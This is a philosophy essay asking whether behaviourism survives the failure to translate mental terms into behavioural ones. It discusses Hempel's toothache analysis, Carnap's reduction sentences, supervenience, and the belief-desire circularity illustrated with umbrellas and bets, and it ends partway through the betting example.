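# Can behaviourism survive the failure to translate mental terms into behavioural terms?

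## Two behaviourist claims: what mental words mean, and what mental facts are

Behaviourism is a family of views in psychology and the philosophy of mind that put behaviour, rather than private experience or inner processes, at the centre of any account of the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, it was popular from about the 1920s until the beginnings of cognitive science, whose growth the entry dates from roughly 1960. The psychologists John Watson and B. F. Skinner were its leading figures in the laboratory, and the philosophers Gilbert Ryle, Carl Hempel and W. V. O. Quine were sympathetic to it. Philosophical behaviourists usually held two claims together. The claim about language is that words such as "pain" and "believes" mean something about behaviour. The claim about the world is that being in pain, or believing something, is nothing over and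 above behaving in certain ways and being disposed to do so. Most philosophers think the claim about language has failed. Whether the claim about the world fails too depends on how the two are connected.

### The Newcomers

The MIT philosopher Alex Byrne introduces the subject with a story in *Handout 6*, from a 2011 MIT OpenCourseWare course on minds and machines. Green-tinged humanoids called the Newcomers settle among human beings. Their inner structure is nothing like ours, but they move and make sounds just as we do. A rabble-rousing politician suggests that they have no minds at all, meaning no beliefs, hopes, intentions or conscious experience. Their Leader replies, in a version of Shylock's speech, that Newcomers cry out when pricked, laugh when tickled and answer when asked something, so if humans have minds, Newcomers do too.

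One could take the Leader to be offering very good evidence that the Newcomers have minds. Hardly anyone would object to that, since people ordinarily judge what others think and feel by their behaviour. But evidence can mislead, and the politician could admit that the evidence is against him and still be right. Byrne points out that the behaviourist wants more than evidence. On the behaviourist's view, anything that behaves just as the Newcomers do is *guaranteed* to have a mind, so the politician's suggestion could not possibly be true.

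"Behaviour warrants the attribution of belief" does not entail "believing consists in behaviour". A thermometer reading warrants the judgement that a child has a fever, but the fever does not consist in the reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless describes the step from the first claim about belief to the second as short and in some ways appealing. People do learn words like "believe" and "desire" by hearing them applied to creatures that behave in certain ways.

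### Behaviour and dispositions

Byrne says only that the Newcomers move and emit sounds, because "behaviour" covers two things. Physical behaviour is change in a creature's body, perhaps in relation to its environment, such as an arm going up or sounds leaving a mouth. Agential behaviour is what a creature does, such as raising its arm or saying that it is time for lunch. If somebody else lifts a creature's arm, the arm's going up is physical behaviour, but the creature has not raised it. Describing the Newcomers as *saying* things would already credit them with something very like a mind, which the politician disputes. The behaviourist theses below therefore all concern physical behaviour. Ryle meant agential behaviour, so Byrne leaves Ryle's version out of his classification.

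A behaviourist account of the mind needs more than actual behaviour. A person with a toothache may sit still through a meeting, and people never have occasion to express most of what they believe. Behaviourists therefore speak of dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. Fragility is the standard example. Roughly, a fragile glass is one that would break if someone struck or dropped it, even if nobody ever does.

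The approximation has known faults, which Markus Schlosser of University College Dublin describes in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*. A sorcerer might be ready to toughen a fragile glass at the moment of any blow, so that the glass is fragile but would not break if struck. Or the sorcerer might be ready to make a paper cup fragile whenever something was about to hit it, so that the cup would break if struck although it is not now fragile. So "is disposed to" does not simply mean "would". Many philosophers now refer instead to a disposition's causal basis, the internal property that brings about the characteristic result in the right circumstances, such as the molecular structure of a glass. The Newcomers, then, share our dispositions to behave, but the causal bases of those dispositions are quite different. A behaviourist holds that this difference does not affect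 whether they have minds.

### How the claim about words was supposed to support the claim about facts

Schlosser divides traditional philosophical behaviourism into an analytical and an ontological component. The analytical component is that statements about mental phenomena can be analysed, or translated, into statements about behaviour and behavioural dispositions that have the same meaning and contain no mental words. Translating all such statements would conceptually reduce the mental to the behavioural. The ontological component is that having a mental state consists in having certain dispositions and displaying them. This is an ontological reduction, which by itself implies nothing about meaning.

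On the traditional view, the claim about what mental words mean was supposed to establish the claim about what mental facts are. Suppose that "she believes it is raining" means, roughly, that she is disposed to assert that it is raining when someone asks. Then her belief is nothing more than that disposition, just as being a bachelor is nothing more than being an unmarried man. The argument is good if its premise is true. If the premise is false, the conclusion may still be true, but behaviourists need another argument for it.

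Some behaviourists have never based their case on what mental words mean. Rowland Stout, a present-day defender, puts the central claim in *Behaviourism* as one about what it *is* to be in a certain state of mind, which is to be disposed to behave in a certain way. The usual model for such claims comes from chemistry. Being water is the same property as being H₂O, but "water" does not mean "H₂O". People used the word competently for centuries without knowing what water is made of, and they could not have found out by reflecting on the word's meaning. Similarly, pain could be a behavioural disposition even though "pain" does not mean one. The comparison shows that the position is coherent but does little to make it likely. Chemists established the identity by finding out what water is made of, and a similar inquiry into pain would seem to lead into the brain, towards the causal bases that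 the behaviourist considers irrelevant.

"Ontological behaviourism" is a convenient name for the claim that all mental facts are behavioural facts. Jaegwon Kim's textbook *Philosophy of Mind* uses it in much the same way, for the view that there are no psychological facts beyond the behavioural ones. Sander Verhaegh's paper on Quine, *Mental States are like Diseases*, defines it differently, as the denial that mental entities exist, though Verhaegh adds that few of the people he has in mind would flatly deny that they do. Watson, who held that thought processes "are really motor habits in the larynx", was saying what thinking is, not denying that it exists. Outright denial is closer to what Byrne calls eliminative behaviourism, on which ordinary talk of minds is as mistaken as seventeenth-century talk of witches. An eliminativist would not be moved by the Leader's speech, because on this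 view neither the Newcomers nor we have minds. Verhaegh also does not count logical (that is, analytical) behaviourists as ontological behaviourists, because Hempel, who proposed to translate psychology into physical terms, dismissed the question whether minds exist as a pseudo-problem.

### Supervenience

Any ontological reduction requires at least supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when there cannot be a difference in the first without a difference in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a perfect forger who reproduces an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same shapes and colours as the original, since these supervene on the arrangement of the molecules, but it need not have the same price.

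Supervenient behaviourism applies the idea to minds: necessarily, if x and y share every behavioural disposition, they share every mental property. With B for behavioural dispositions, M for mental properties and w₁ and w₂ for possible worlds (complete ways things could be), the formula is:

According to the behaviourist claim about mental facts, any two individuals with exactly the same behavioural properties also have exactly the same mental properties, whether they are in the same possible world or in different ones.

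The formula compares creatures across worlds because behaviour would guarantee very little if the comparison held only within a single world. The formula would then allow one world in which everyone with a certain set of dispositions is in pain and another in which everyone with exactly those dispositions feels nothing. Kim called this cross-world relation strong supervenience.

The "cannot" has to be strong as well. The behaviourist means that no two possible creatures, under any laws of nature, could differ mentally without differing in behaviour. By a law of physics, metals that differ in electrical conductivity also differ in thermal conductivity, but perhaps that law could have been different. Even someone who believed in immaterial souls could accept that a law of this kind links mental states to behaviour.

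Byrne sets out four theses. He considers analytical behaviourism not very plausible, but thinks the other three "have a bit of life in them yet".

| Thesis | Content | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical behaviourism | Statements in mental vocabulary have an analysis in the vocabulary of physical behaviour alone | A mental statement with no such analysis |
| Behaviour as necessary | Necessarily, anything without physical behavioural dispositions of a certain kind and complexity has no mental life | A thinking stone, an utterly incurable paralytic who thinks, a disembodied mind |
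| Behaviour as sufficient | Necessarily, anything with physical behavioural dispositions of a certain kind and complexity has a mental life | Rich behaviour with no mental states at all |
| Supervenient behaviourism | Any two possible creatures that differ in their types of mental state differ in their types of behavioural disposition | Two creatures with the same dispositions, one in intense pain and the other not |

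Supervenient behaviourism is easier to refute than the claim that behaviour is sufficient for a mind. A critic of sufficiency needs a creature that behaves as if it had a mind but has none, whereas a critic of supervenience needs only two creatures that behave alike and differ in one mental respect, even if both have full mental lives. Hilary Putnam's example of people who feel pain but have no tendency to show it counts against the claim that pain requires pain behaviour, and Ned Block's example of a machine that answers from a list counts against sufficiency. Byrne remarks that a hidden difference will be less convincing for beliefs and desires than for pain, and leaves the reader to work out why. A plausible answer is that the feeling of pain might remain when every outward sign is gone. If two people would say and do the same things in every circumstance, it is much harder to see what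 would make one a believer and the other a doubter. A behaviourist might well give up the claim about sensations and keep it for beliefs and desires.

### Why the entailment runs one way

Analytical behaviourism entails supervenient behaviourism. Suppose "is in pain" has a translation, T, in purely behavioural terms. Because the two have the same meaning, any possible creature is in pain if and only if it satisfies T. And because T mentions only behavioural dispositions, two creatures that share all their behavioural dispositions either both satisfy T or both fail to. So either both are in pain or neither is. The same reasoning applies to every other mental term.

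Conversely, supervenience can guarantee a behavioural description that is necessarily equivalent to "in pain" without providing a translation. If mental facts supervene on behavioural facts, then joining the complete behavioural profiles of all possible creatures in pain with "or" gives a description true of exactly those creatures. But this description may be infinitely long, and nobody who understands the word "pain" could write it out or recognise it on sight. Reflecting on the word need not reveal which profiles belong in the description either, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, supervenience can hold with logical necessity without anyone being able to know it a priori.

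A simpler case makes the same point. David Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, imagines a grid of a million tiny spots, each either light or dark, which together form a picture. The picture and its overall look are real. The picture cannot differ without some difference in the arrangement of light and dark, although many changes to single spots leave its look the same. If the picture looks like a face, the arrangement of the spots determines that it does. Yet "looks like a face" does not mean any list of light and dark positions, and a child can see the face without knowing that there are spots.

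Lewis was defending materialism, and the spots in his picture stood for atoms. Behaviourists need them to stand for behavioural dispositions, which is a substantial change. Lewis holds that where something large supervenes on things that are small and many, supervenience *is* reduction. This is easy to accept for a picture, because a picture is made of its spots. But behaviourists and their opponents disagree about whether a belief is made of behavioural dispositions in anything like that way.

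Supervenience can hold without reduction. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a circle, whose area and radius supervene on each other although they cannot each determine the other. Even the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt, because the arithmetical fact cannot vary. Ontological behaviourism therefore needs both supervenient behaviourism and an account of *why* mental facts and behavioural facts go together. A counterexample to supervenience would refute both forms of behaviourism, but a proof of supervenience would not be enough to establish the ontological form.

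Supervenience also does not provide a method for inferring mental states from behaviour. It implies that a perfect behavioural duplicate of a person who fears dogs also fears dogs. But any creature we are likely to meet will have dispositions only somewhat like that person's, and supervenience does not settle what to conclude about such a creature or specify which dispositions make up the fear.

### Which dispositions count

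All of this depends on which dispositions count as behavioural, and Byrne shows how easily too many can be included. His fingers would twitch if someone inserted a probe into a certain region of his brain, so in one sense he has a behavioural disposition to twitch when probed. If dispositions like this one count, almost any difference between two brains will be a difference in behavioural dispositions, because some probe would reveal it. Supervenient behaviourism would then amount to little more than the claim that minds do not differ unless something physical differs, which people who identify pain with a brain state could accept. The Newcomers would also no longer share our dispositions, since a probe in the same place would affect them quite differently.

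Byrne excludes such cases because they conflict with the idea behind behaviourism, that inner organisation is irrelevant to whether someone has a mind. This seems right, but he does not say exactly where the boundary lies, and it is not obvious where it should. What a person would do when questioned, insulted or offered money surely counts, but it is less clear whether her behaviour under a drug would, since the drug acts on the brain as the probe does, only less precisely. Drawing the line case by case to exclude every counterexample would protect behaviourism from refutation but make it empty.

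Agential dispositions could make the claim trivial in another way. If the list includes dispositions to *lie* or to *warn*, two creatures that share the whole list already share much of their psychology, so it is unsurprising that they are mentally alike.

Behaviourists also face a difficulty about how much of a person's surroundings to include. A person who sees a dagger and a person who hallucinates one might, for a moment, have the same tendencies to reach and to cry out. If seeing is a mental state, the two differ mentally. Byrne's definition of physical behaviour allows for change "in relation to" the environment, so a behaviourist can reply that only the person who sees the dagger is disposed to reach for an actual one. This reply may work, but then some of the relevant facts about behaviour are not facts about the body alone.

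### Advice to psychologists

Unlike these views, methodological behaviourism is advice on how to do psychology, namely to study behaviour without appealing to mental states or trying to construct accounts of inner processing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds it above all in Watson's writings and gives the usual argument for it, that science requires public evidence and mental states are private. This argument assumes that there are private mental states, which ontological behaviourists deny. An experimenter could follow Watson's advice and still believe in an immaterial soul. Nor did psychologists refute ontological behaviourism when they later returned to studying inner processes, because its defenders can allow that something inside a creature produces its behaviour and still maintain that its having a mind consists in its behavioural dispositions.

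## Paul's toothache: translating psychology into physical terms

The best-known attempt to translate a psychological sentence into physical terms is Carl Hempel's analysis of "Paul has a toothache". Hempel published it in French in 1935, and an English version, "The Logical Analysis of Psychology", followed in 1949. He was one of the logical positivists, who worked mainly in Vienna and Berlin and wanted all the sciences to share one language in which anyone could check anyone else's claims by observation. The language of physics was the only one they knew that seemed suitable. Psychology was an awkward case because a sentence about Paul's pain appears to report something that only Paul can observe.

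### The list of test sentences

Hempel asked what "Paul has a toothache" means, and answered by listing circumstances that would verify it. In the passage Verhaegh quotes, Paul weeps and makes certain gestures, he says "I have a toothache" when asked what is wrong, and a closer look reveals a decayed tooth with exposed pulp. Sean Crawford, in *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory*, points to the other entries on the list, which concern Paul's blood pressure, his digestion and certain processes in his central nervous system.

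Hempel used verificationism, the theory that a statement's meaning consists in the conditions that would verify it, to turn a list of symptoms into a translation. If this theory is right, two sentences have the same meaning when they are true and false in the same conditions. A complete list of test sentences would describe every condition that bears on whether Paul has a toothache, so the list, joined with "and", would have the same content as the original sentence. Because the test sentences mention only sounds, movements, teeth and nerves, they would express that content without the word "toothache".

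As it stands, the list would make a poor definition. The University of Vermont's *Mini-Assignment for Hempel's "The Logical Analysis of Psychology"* notes that Hempel called his five conditions only a partial list, and it asks students to look for toothaches without the conditions and for the conditions without a toothache. Toothaches without the conditions are easy to find, since Paul may keep a straight face and deny that anything is wrong, or his tooth may be cracked and not decayed. An example of the conditions without a toothache might be a man whose dentist has just numbed a rotten tooth and who weeps and complains to get a day off work. Only the condition about the nervous system could rule him out, and Hempel left it unspecified, writing only "such and such processes". The list also seems slightly circular, since Paul's words are good evidence only if he understands them and wants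 to tell the truth.

The list is not strictly behaviourist either. The Newcomers could satisfy the entries about weeping and speaking but would fail the one about the nervous system and probably the one about the tooth. A behaviourist would not deny that they have toothaches on those grounds. Hempel claimed that psychology can be translated into the language of physics, which covers much more than behaviour.

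Hempel's view that the existence of minds is a pseudo-problem depends on the same theory of meaning. He holds that mental words, when used legitimately, are only abbreviations for physical statements. Someone who knows that the average family has 1.8 children and then asks where the average family lives has misunderstood an abbreviation. Hempel thinks a philosopher makes the same kind of mistake if he knows all the physical facts about Paul and then asks whether Paul's pain really exists.

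### "Mr A is now excited"

Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of logical positivists, had defended the general thesis earlier in "Psychology in Physical Language" (1932–33), which the anthology *Logical Positivism* reprints in English. He compared the sentence "Mr A is now excited" with "This wooden support is very firm". We judge that a support is firm from its shape and colour, together with a general rule that supports that look like this usually turn out to be firm. We judge that A is excited in the same way, from his face, his gestures or even his handwriting, together with a similar rule about people. Either judgement can be wrong even when we have observed the signs correctly, so in making it we must be claiming more than that the signs were present.

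Carnap thought this something more was, in the wooden support, a physical structure that gives it certain dispositions, such as barely bending under a light load. In A, it was a physical structure of his body, especially of his central nervous system. Its marks include a high pulse, rapid breathing, and dispositions to make agitated movements and to give "vehement and factually unsatisfactory answers to questions".

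Carnap expected nearly every psychologist of his time to object that excitement is something beyond the bodily state, which only accompanies or expresses it. He replied first that no physicist would say this about the wood's firmness, because a hidden power of firmness behind the wood's structure would seem like mythology. He also replied that nobody could test whether this further thing was present in another person, and he held that a sentence has no content beyond what can be tested.

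Carnap also relied on the second reply to answer the argument from analogy. According to that argument, when I am angry I have a feeling as well as a red face, so when another man behaves as I do, he probably has the feeling too. Carnap accepted that arguments from analogy can be good. If I find matches in one box, I may infer that a similar box also contains matches. But I can check that inference by opening the second box. If the other man's feeling is not a physical state, I have no way to check whether he has it. Carnap concluded that the statement that the other man has such a feeling is meaningless, not just uncertain.

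This argument depends on verificationism. Without it, the fact that nobody else can detect a feeling doesn't make talk of that feeling meaningless. Verificationism also has an implausible consequence in Paul's case. People talked about toothaches for centuries before anyone measured blood pressure. If the meaning of "toothache" consists of the tests for it, each new diagnostic instrument changes that meaning. It seems much more natural to say that dentists learned something new about toothaches.

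### Synonyms or laws of nature?

On the usual reading, Hempel and Carnap were making claims about synonymy. Crawford quotes the philosopher John Searle, who wrote in 2004 that, for the logical behaviourists, pains are by definition dispositions to behave, just as triangles are by definition three-sided figures. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor had described the doctrine in similar terms in the 1960s. On this reading, anyone who understood the word "toothache" could in principle discover the translation just by thinking about it. In the 1950s, defenders of the mind–brain identity theory are supposed to have replaced this claim about meaning with one that only science could establish, that sensations are brain processes.

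Crawford thinks this story is largely a myth. Reflecting on the word "toothache" does not reveal anything about blood pressure, and he thinks Hempel obviously knew this. Other commentators had noticed the odd entries in the list and typically concluded that Hempel had analysed the word badly. Crawford concludes that Hempel's "translations" were statements of equivalence that scientists would have to discover, not analyses reached by reflecting on the word.

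His best evidence comes from Carnap, who distinguished two kinds of equivalence. Two sentences are logically equivalent if each follows from the other by logic alone, and physically equivalent if each follows from the other by logic together with the laws of nature. In a 1933 letter to the philosopher Herbert Feigl, Carnap applied the distinction to the sentence "N. has a visual image of a house". He regarded it as logically equivalent to "The organism of N. is in the state of house-imagining", which is little closer to physics. He regarded it as only physically equivalent to a sentence describing an electrochemical condition of N.'s body, and he agreed with Feigl that this second equivalence was synthetic, meaning that it depended on more than the meanings of the words.

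Much in Carnap's own paper supports Crawford. Carnap explained that physicists once defined temperature by what happens when a little mercury touches a body, and later as the mean kinetic energy of molecules. He expected definitions of psychological terms to change in the same way as physiology advanced, whereas nobody expects an experiment to change the definition of "bachelor". Crawford's other example from the paper is weaker. Carnap was impressed by graphology, the study of character through handwriting, and recommended statistical research into which kinds of script go with which traits. But he kept this research separate from defining the traits, so it does not show that he took the definitions to be correlations.

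Other passages in Carnap fit Crawford's account less well. Carnap called his thesis provable. He said that physical translation needs no accurate knowledge of the nervous system and "is feasible even at present". He also held that psychological sentences would remain translatable even if psychologists never found physical definitions for their concepts. He could hardly have been so confident if the thesis had depended on laws that nobody had yet discovered.

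He could be confident because his present-day translations identify a bodily state by its effect on observers. "A is excited" becomes, roughly, "A's body is in a state that leads people who perceive it to record that A is excited". Carnap compared this to forecasting the weather with a tree frog. A person can use the frog's climbing to identify a condition of the atmosphere without being able to describe it in physical terms, and in time science replaces the frog with a barometer. The comparison is ingenious, but a translation at the tree-frog stage is very easy to produce. It identifies the state by mentioning the word "excited", and we learn almost nothing from it about what excited people do.

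*Methodology* (2000), an editorial introduction to a group of Hempel's essays, offers a reading between the two. It treats it as a matter of logic that a sentence about a toothache is equivalent to *some* physical sentence, and as an empirical matter which one. This reading seems to fit the texts best. Crawford is persuasive about the individual entries in the lists, which nobody could have obtained by analysing meanings. But the guarantee that every psychological sentence has a physical equivalent came from verificationism, which Hempel and Carnap had not arrived at by experiment.

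The name "logical behaviourism" has probably added to the confusion. Hempel coined it in passing in the toothache paper. According to Crawford, "logical" referred to the logical analysis of science, which studies how scientific sentences support one another, and many of those connections are empirical. But the phrase suggested to later readers a doctrine that is true by definition.

### What a lawful equivalence would establish

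If Crawford is even partly right, the failure of Hempel's and Carnap's translations is weak evidence against analytical behaviourism, because Hempel and Carnap were not looking for expressions with the same ordinary meaning as "toothache" or "excited". Crawford thinks the label "analytical behaviourist" fits Gilbert Ryle much better, although Ryle used mental words freely in his analyses and did not want to get rid of them.

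But the translations also give less support to the claim about mental facts. Jaegwon Kim objected that a dualist can accept that a law of nature connects A's excitement with a state of his nerves and still hold that the excitement is something extra. Crawford replies that Kim is begging the question, since Carnap and Hempel were not trying to say what minds ultimately are. This is a fair defence of Carnap and Hempel, but it does not help a behaviourist who wants to say what minds are. Carnap's physical equivalence holds only given the actual laws of nature, and supervenient behaviourism needs a stronger connection.

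The positivists closed this gap with verificationism. On that view, a mental ingredient that made no difference to any test would be no ingredient at all, so the dualist had nothing to add. Once philosophers gave up verificationism, the equivalences were only correlations, and the behaviourist needed another reason to think that excitement is nothing more than its physical side.

### Why "soluble" resists definition

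Carnap gave up complete translation for a different reason, one not specific to minds. In the 1930s he was trying to define scientific terms explicitly. An explicit definition gives a necessary and sufficient condition for applying a term, so the definition can replace the term in any sentence. Terms for dispositions, of which "soluble" is the usual example, are hard to define this way.

The obvious proposal is that a thing is soluble if and only if it dissolves if someone puts it in water. Let S(x) mean that x is soluble, W(x) that someone puts x in water, and D(x) that x dissolves. The proposed definition is:

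S(x) ↔ (W(x) → D(x))

The arrow is the material conditional, the logician's "if ... then". It is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so it is true whenever its first part is false. If nobody ever puts a gold ring in water, W(x) is false of the ring, so "W(x) → D(x)" is true of it. By the definition, the ring is therefore soluble, as is anything else that is never put in water.

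Replacing "if ... then" with "and" produces the opposite mistake. If "soluble" means that someone puts the thing in water *and* it dissolves, then a sugar lump that burns up before it gets wet was never soluble.

We want to say that the lump *would have* dissolved. But the logic that Carnap and Hempel used could not express "would have", because it dealt only with what is actually true or false. Crawford notes that Carnap and others soon recognised that such a logic cannot capture dispositions or laws of nature. Later philosophers do use "would", and have then had to deal with cases like Schlosser's sorcerer.

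Carnap's remedy, which he published in 1936–37, was what he called a reduction sentence:

W(x) → (S(x) ↔ D(x))

In words, if someone puts x in water, then x is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The test condition is now outside the definition. W(x) is false for the dry ring, so the reduction sentence is true whether or not the ring is soluble, and it no longer follows that the ring is soluble.

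| Object | By the explicit definition | By the reduction sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Put in water, dissolves | Soluble | Soluble |
| Put in water, does not dissolve | Not soluble | Not soluble |
| Never put in water | Soluble | Undecided |

A reduction sentence fixes the meaning of "soluble" for things that undergo the test and leaves it undecided for everything else, so it defines the word only in part. It does not translate the word, because we cannot use it to remove "soluble" from the sentence "This dry sugar lump is soluble".

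Scientists can narrow the gap by adding reduction sentences for other tests, but the result is no longer purely a definition. Suppose psychologists adopt two of them for "angry". If someone insults a man, he is angry if and only if he raises his voice. If a doctor takes his pulse, he is angry if and only if it is above 100. Together these imply that whenever someone insults a man while a doctor is taking his pulse, he raises his voice if and only if his pulse is above 100. This prediction does not contain the word "angry", and one man who did not raise his voice but had a pulse above 100 in that situation would refute it. At least one reduction sentence must therefore make a claim about the world. Hempel and the philosopher Arthur Pap both made the general point, and Crawford uses it to argue that Carnap's reduction sentences for psychology cannot all have been true by definition.

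Crawford also thinks that in 1936 Carnap replaced complete definitions with incomplete ones. Later writers supposed that he had given up definitions based on meaning and turned to empirical connections, but on Crawford's account the connections had been mostly empirical from the start.

Nobody concludes from the failure to define "soluble" that solubility is anything more than how substances behave in water and what they are made of. Likewise, the failure to define "angry" is not by itself a reason to think that anger is anything more than physical facts.

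### Anger

In a 1938 passage that Crawford quotes, Carnap wrote that "angry" would be definable in biological terms if we knew a necessary and sufficient condition for anger, either in the nervous system or in outward behaviour. No physiological criterion was known at the time, and the outward symptoms were presumably not necessary, because a person with strong self-control may be able to suppress them. So "angry" could not be defined, at least for the time being. Carnap still considered it reducible, because one can state what would count for or against anger in particular test conditions.

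In the same discussion Carnap denied that anger is the same thing as an angry creature's movements. He compared anger with electric charge. A charged body attracts other bodies, but its charge is not the same thing as the attraction, and it may be charged when nothing is near enough to attract. Anger and charge both produce visible effects according to laws, and people can use those effects as symptoms of the state.

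This account of anger is sensible, but no longer clearly behaviourist. The behaviour is a consequence of the anger, so the anger must be something else, presumably a condition inside the creature. Anger could instead be the *disposition* to make such movements, which a self-controlled person may have without displaying it. But if the disposition is the inner state that causes the movements, a Newcomer with a different inner state might not have it. Carnap does not seem to have worried about this, since his thesis required only that the state be physical.

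### Hempel's retraction

In a footnote he added to the toothache paper in 1947, which Verhaegh quotes, Hempel called the paper's physicalism "too restrictive". He no longer held that every statement of empirical science can be translated into the language of physics without losing content. He held only that one can state test conditions for each such statement in physical terms, and he added that these tests need not exhaust the statement's meaning. W. V. O. Quine rejected even this weaker thesis because he thought experience tests groups of statements rather than single statements.

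The retraction undermined Hempel's reason for dismissing the question of whether minds exist. He had argued that mental words merely abbreviate physical descriptions. But if a sentence about Paul's toothache has content that the physical tests leave out, then "toothache" is not an abbreviation, and it makes sense to ask what the remaining content is about. It may still be about something physical, but this now needs an argument.

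Carnap also revised his view. In remarks from 1957 that follow the reprint of his paper in *Logical Positivism*, he recommended that scientific psychology stop defining its terms as dispositions to overt behaviour and instead introduce them as theoretical concepts, linked to observation by rules. But he insisted that the main thesis of physicalism was unchanged, and that psychological statements still describe a person's physical state. The thesis he kept was therefore about physical states rather than behaviour.

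Hempel returned to the subject in 1969 in "Reduction: Ontological and Linguistic Facets". The title refers to two questions that his theory of meaning had once allowed him to treat as one: whether the things a science studies are purely physical, and whether one can derive its terms and laws from those of physics.

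## The umbrella: why one belief cannot be defined by behaviour alone

Carnap could not define "angry" by outward behaviour because people with strong self-control can hide their anger. Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), and Peter Geach, in *Mental Acts* (1957), gave reasons to think that a condition added to the definition to exclude such people will itself contain a mental word. How people act on a belief depends on what they want, and how they act on a want depends on what they believe, so a behaviourist cannot define either without having already defined the other. Schlosser reports that most philosophers consider this circularity the most damaging problem for philosophical behaviourism.

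### What a belief leads someone to do

The usual example is an umbrella. George Bealer (1978), in *An Inconsistency in Functionalism*, quotes the philosopher Gilbert Harman's version, in which the belief that it will rain leads someone to carry an umbrella only if she also wants not to get wet. A person who enjoys the rain may have the same belief and leave her umbrella at home. Likewise, someone who wants to stay dry takes an umbrella only if she thinks that it may rain, that umbrellas keep the rain off, and that the object in the hall stand is an umbrella. So "she is disposed to take an umbrella when she goes out" does not define "she believes it will rain" until we add "if she wants to stay dry", and a definition of that want will have to mention a belief about rain.

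Geach aimed his version at Gilbert Ryle, who had written that a gardener who expects rain leaves the watering can in the toolshed, keeps his coat handy and beds out more seedlings. Ullin Place's *Ryle's Behaviorism* (1999) quotes Geach's reply that these actions look like those of a man who expects rain only because we assume he wants the garden to do well. A discontented gardener who hoped to ruin it could have the same expectation and behave differently. Geach also mentions Samuel Johnson, who did penance by standing bareheaded in the market-place at Uttoxeter. Johnson may have gone out early and waited for the threatened shower. If so, he was acting on his belief that it would rain, but nobody could have recognised this without knowing that he wished to do penance. Place remarks that Geach argued only that belief needs desire, and that others added the converse.

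This problem differs from the one Carnap had with "soluble". The test for solubility is to put the thing in water, which we can describe without mentioning another disposition of the same kind, but the test for a belief about rain includes a desire. Schlosser rejects the reply that a person who would not take the umbrella today is still disposed to take it, just as a glass wrapped in packing is still fragile. He thinks the connection with desire is part of what a belief is. Packing merely stops a fragile glass from breaking, whereas nobody could understand what beliefs are without knowing that they guide people towards what they want.

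### Jones's aunt and life on Mars

Chisholm tested the behaviourist's programme on expectation, the attitude he thought it was most likely to define successfully. Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. A behaviourist might say that Jones is in a bodily state that would be "fulfilled" if he met her there in that time, or "disrupted" if he did not. Psychologists could perhaps explain fulfilment as reinforcement and disruption as surprise or shock, so neither word need be a mental term.

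But Jones may meet his aunt and take her for somebody else, in which case nothing is fulfilled, so we must add that he recognises her. He may also be standing in the railway station thinking it is the bus terminal, and then meeting her will surprise him and missing her will not. So we must add where he believes he is. If he does not much care about his aunt and stays only a minute, he may feel nothing either way, so we must add that he is looking for her. Even then, he may be too busy satisfying some stronger desire to react. Each addition is reasonable, but each uses a mental term, which the definition was supposed to avoid.

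Chisholm did not claim to have proved that no definition could succeed. He allowed that reinforcement and frustration might be enough to describe the simple expectations of infants and animals, and that someone might one day show how to build human beliefs out of these. He objected to R. B. Braithwaite's 1946 proposal that, roughly, a man believes something if he acts in ways that would satisfy his "springs of action" if it were true and would not if it were false. Chisholm's counterexample was people who wished to survive a trip over Niagara Falls and correctly believed that the water at the bottom was deep, but went over in ways that did not satisfy the wish, presumably because some of their other beliefs were false. Braithwaite would also need to define "springs of action" without mentioning desires.

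Donald Davidson, in *Mental Events*, makes the same point about answers to questions, which might seem the most direct evidence of belief. He tries to say, without mental words, what it is for a man to believe that there is life on Mars. The first attempt is that when someone near the man produces the sound "Is there life on Mars?", he produces the sound "Yes". This shows that he has the belief only if he understands English, made his sound on purpose, and made it in response to the other sounds as meaning something in English. He must also have noticed the question. Even then, he might have said "Yes" to please the person asking, so we need to include his motives as well.

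Past failures to define a belief by behaviour don't show that the next attempt will fail, but Davidson thinks there is "system in the failures". Beliefs and desires affect behaviour only in combination with further beliefs, desires and acts of attention, and he sees no limit to how many of these may matter. Even if we found a behavioural description true of all and only the people who believe in life on Mars, he thinks nothing could reasonably persuade us that we had found it. He offers these remarks as hints rather than a proof. They seem convincing as far as they go, but they concern the definition of one mental word at a time. Two people with exactly the same dispositions to speak and act might still have to share the same belief about Mars, even if nobody could write down which of those dispositions make up the belief.

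Place gives a reason to think that beliefs and desires could be dispositions despite the circle. By Ohm's law, the current through a wire equals the voltage across it divided by its resistance, so predicting the current requires knowing both. A current of 2 amperes may come from 10 volts and a resistance of 5 ohms, or from 2 volts and 1 ohm. Yet nobody concludes that resistance is anything more than how a wire behaves in circuits.

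Measuring a belief is like measuring a wire's resistance, but an engineer can connect the wire to a battery whose voltage she has already checked. To measure a belief in the same way, we would need a desire whose strength we already knew.

### Two people who carry umbrellas

Some arithmetic makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is a nuisance that costs a person 1 unit of whatever she values. Let p be the probability she gives to rain and L the loss she would suffer from getting wet, in the same units. If she tries to do as well as she can on average, she will carry the umbrella when

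p × L > 1

Anna gives rain a probability of 0.2, but she is wearing a silk dress and would lose 10 by getting wet. Ben gives rain a probability of 0.8 but would lose only 2. Without an umbrella, Anna's expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 and Ben's is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Both exceed the loss of 1 from carrying an umbrella, so both carry one, and someone watching them leave the house could not tell which of them expects rain.

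A bet can show whether Anna and Ben hold different beliefs about rain. We offer each of them a ticket that costs 0.50 and pays 1 if it rains, so the buyer gains 0.50 if it rains and loses 0.50 if it doesn't. Anna's expected result is 0.2 × 0.50 − 0.8 × 0.50, a loss of 0.30, so she refuses. Ben's is a gain of 0.30, so he accepts. The bet works like the engineer's battery. We can infer their beliefs from their choices because we assume that we know what the money is worth to each of them.

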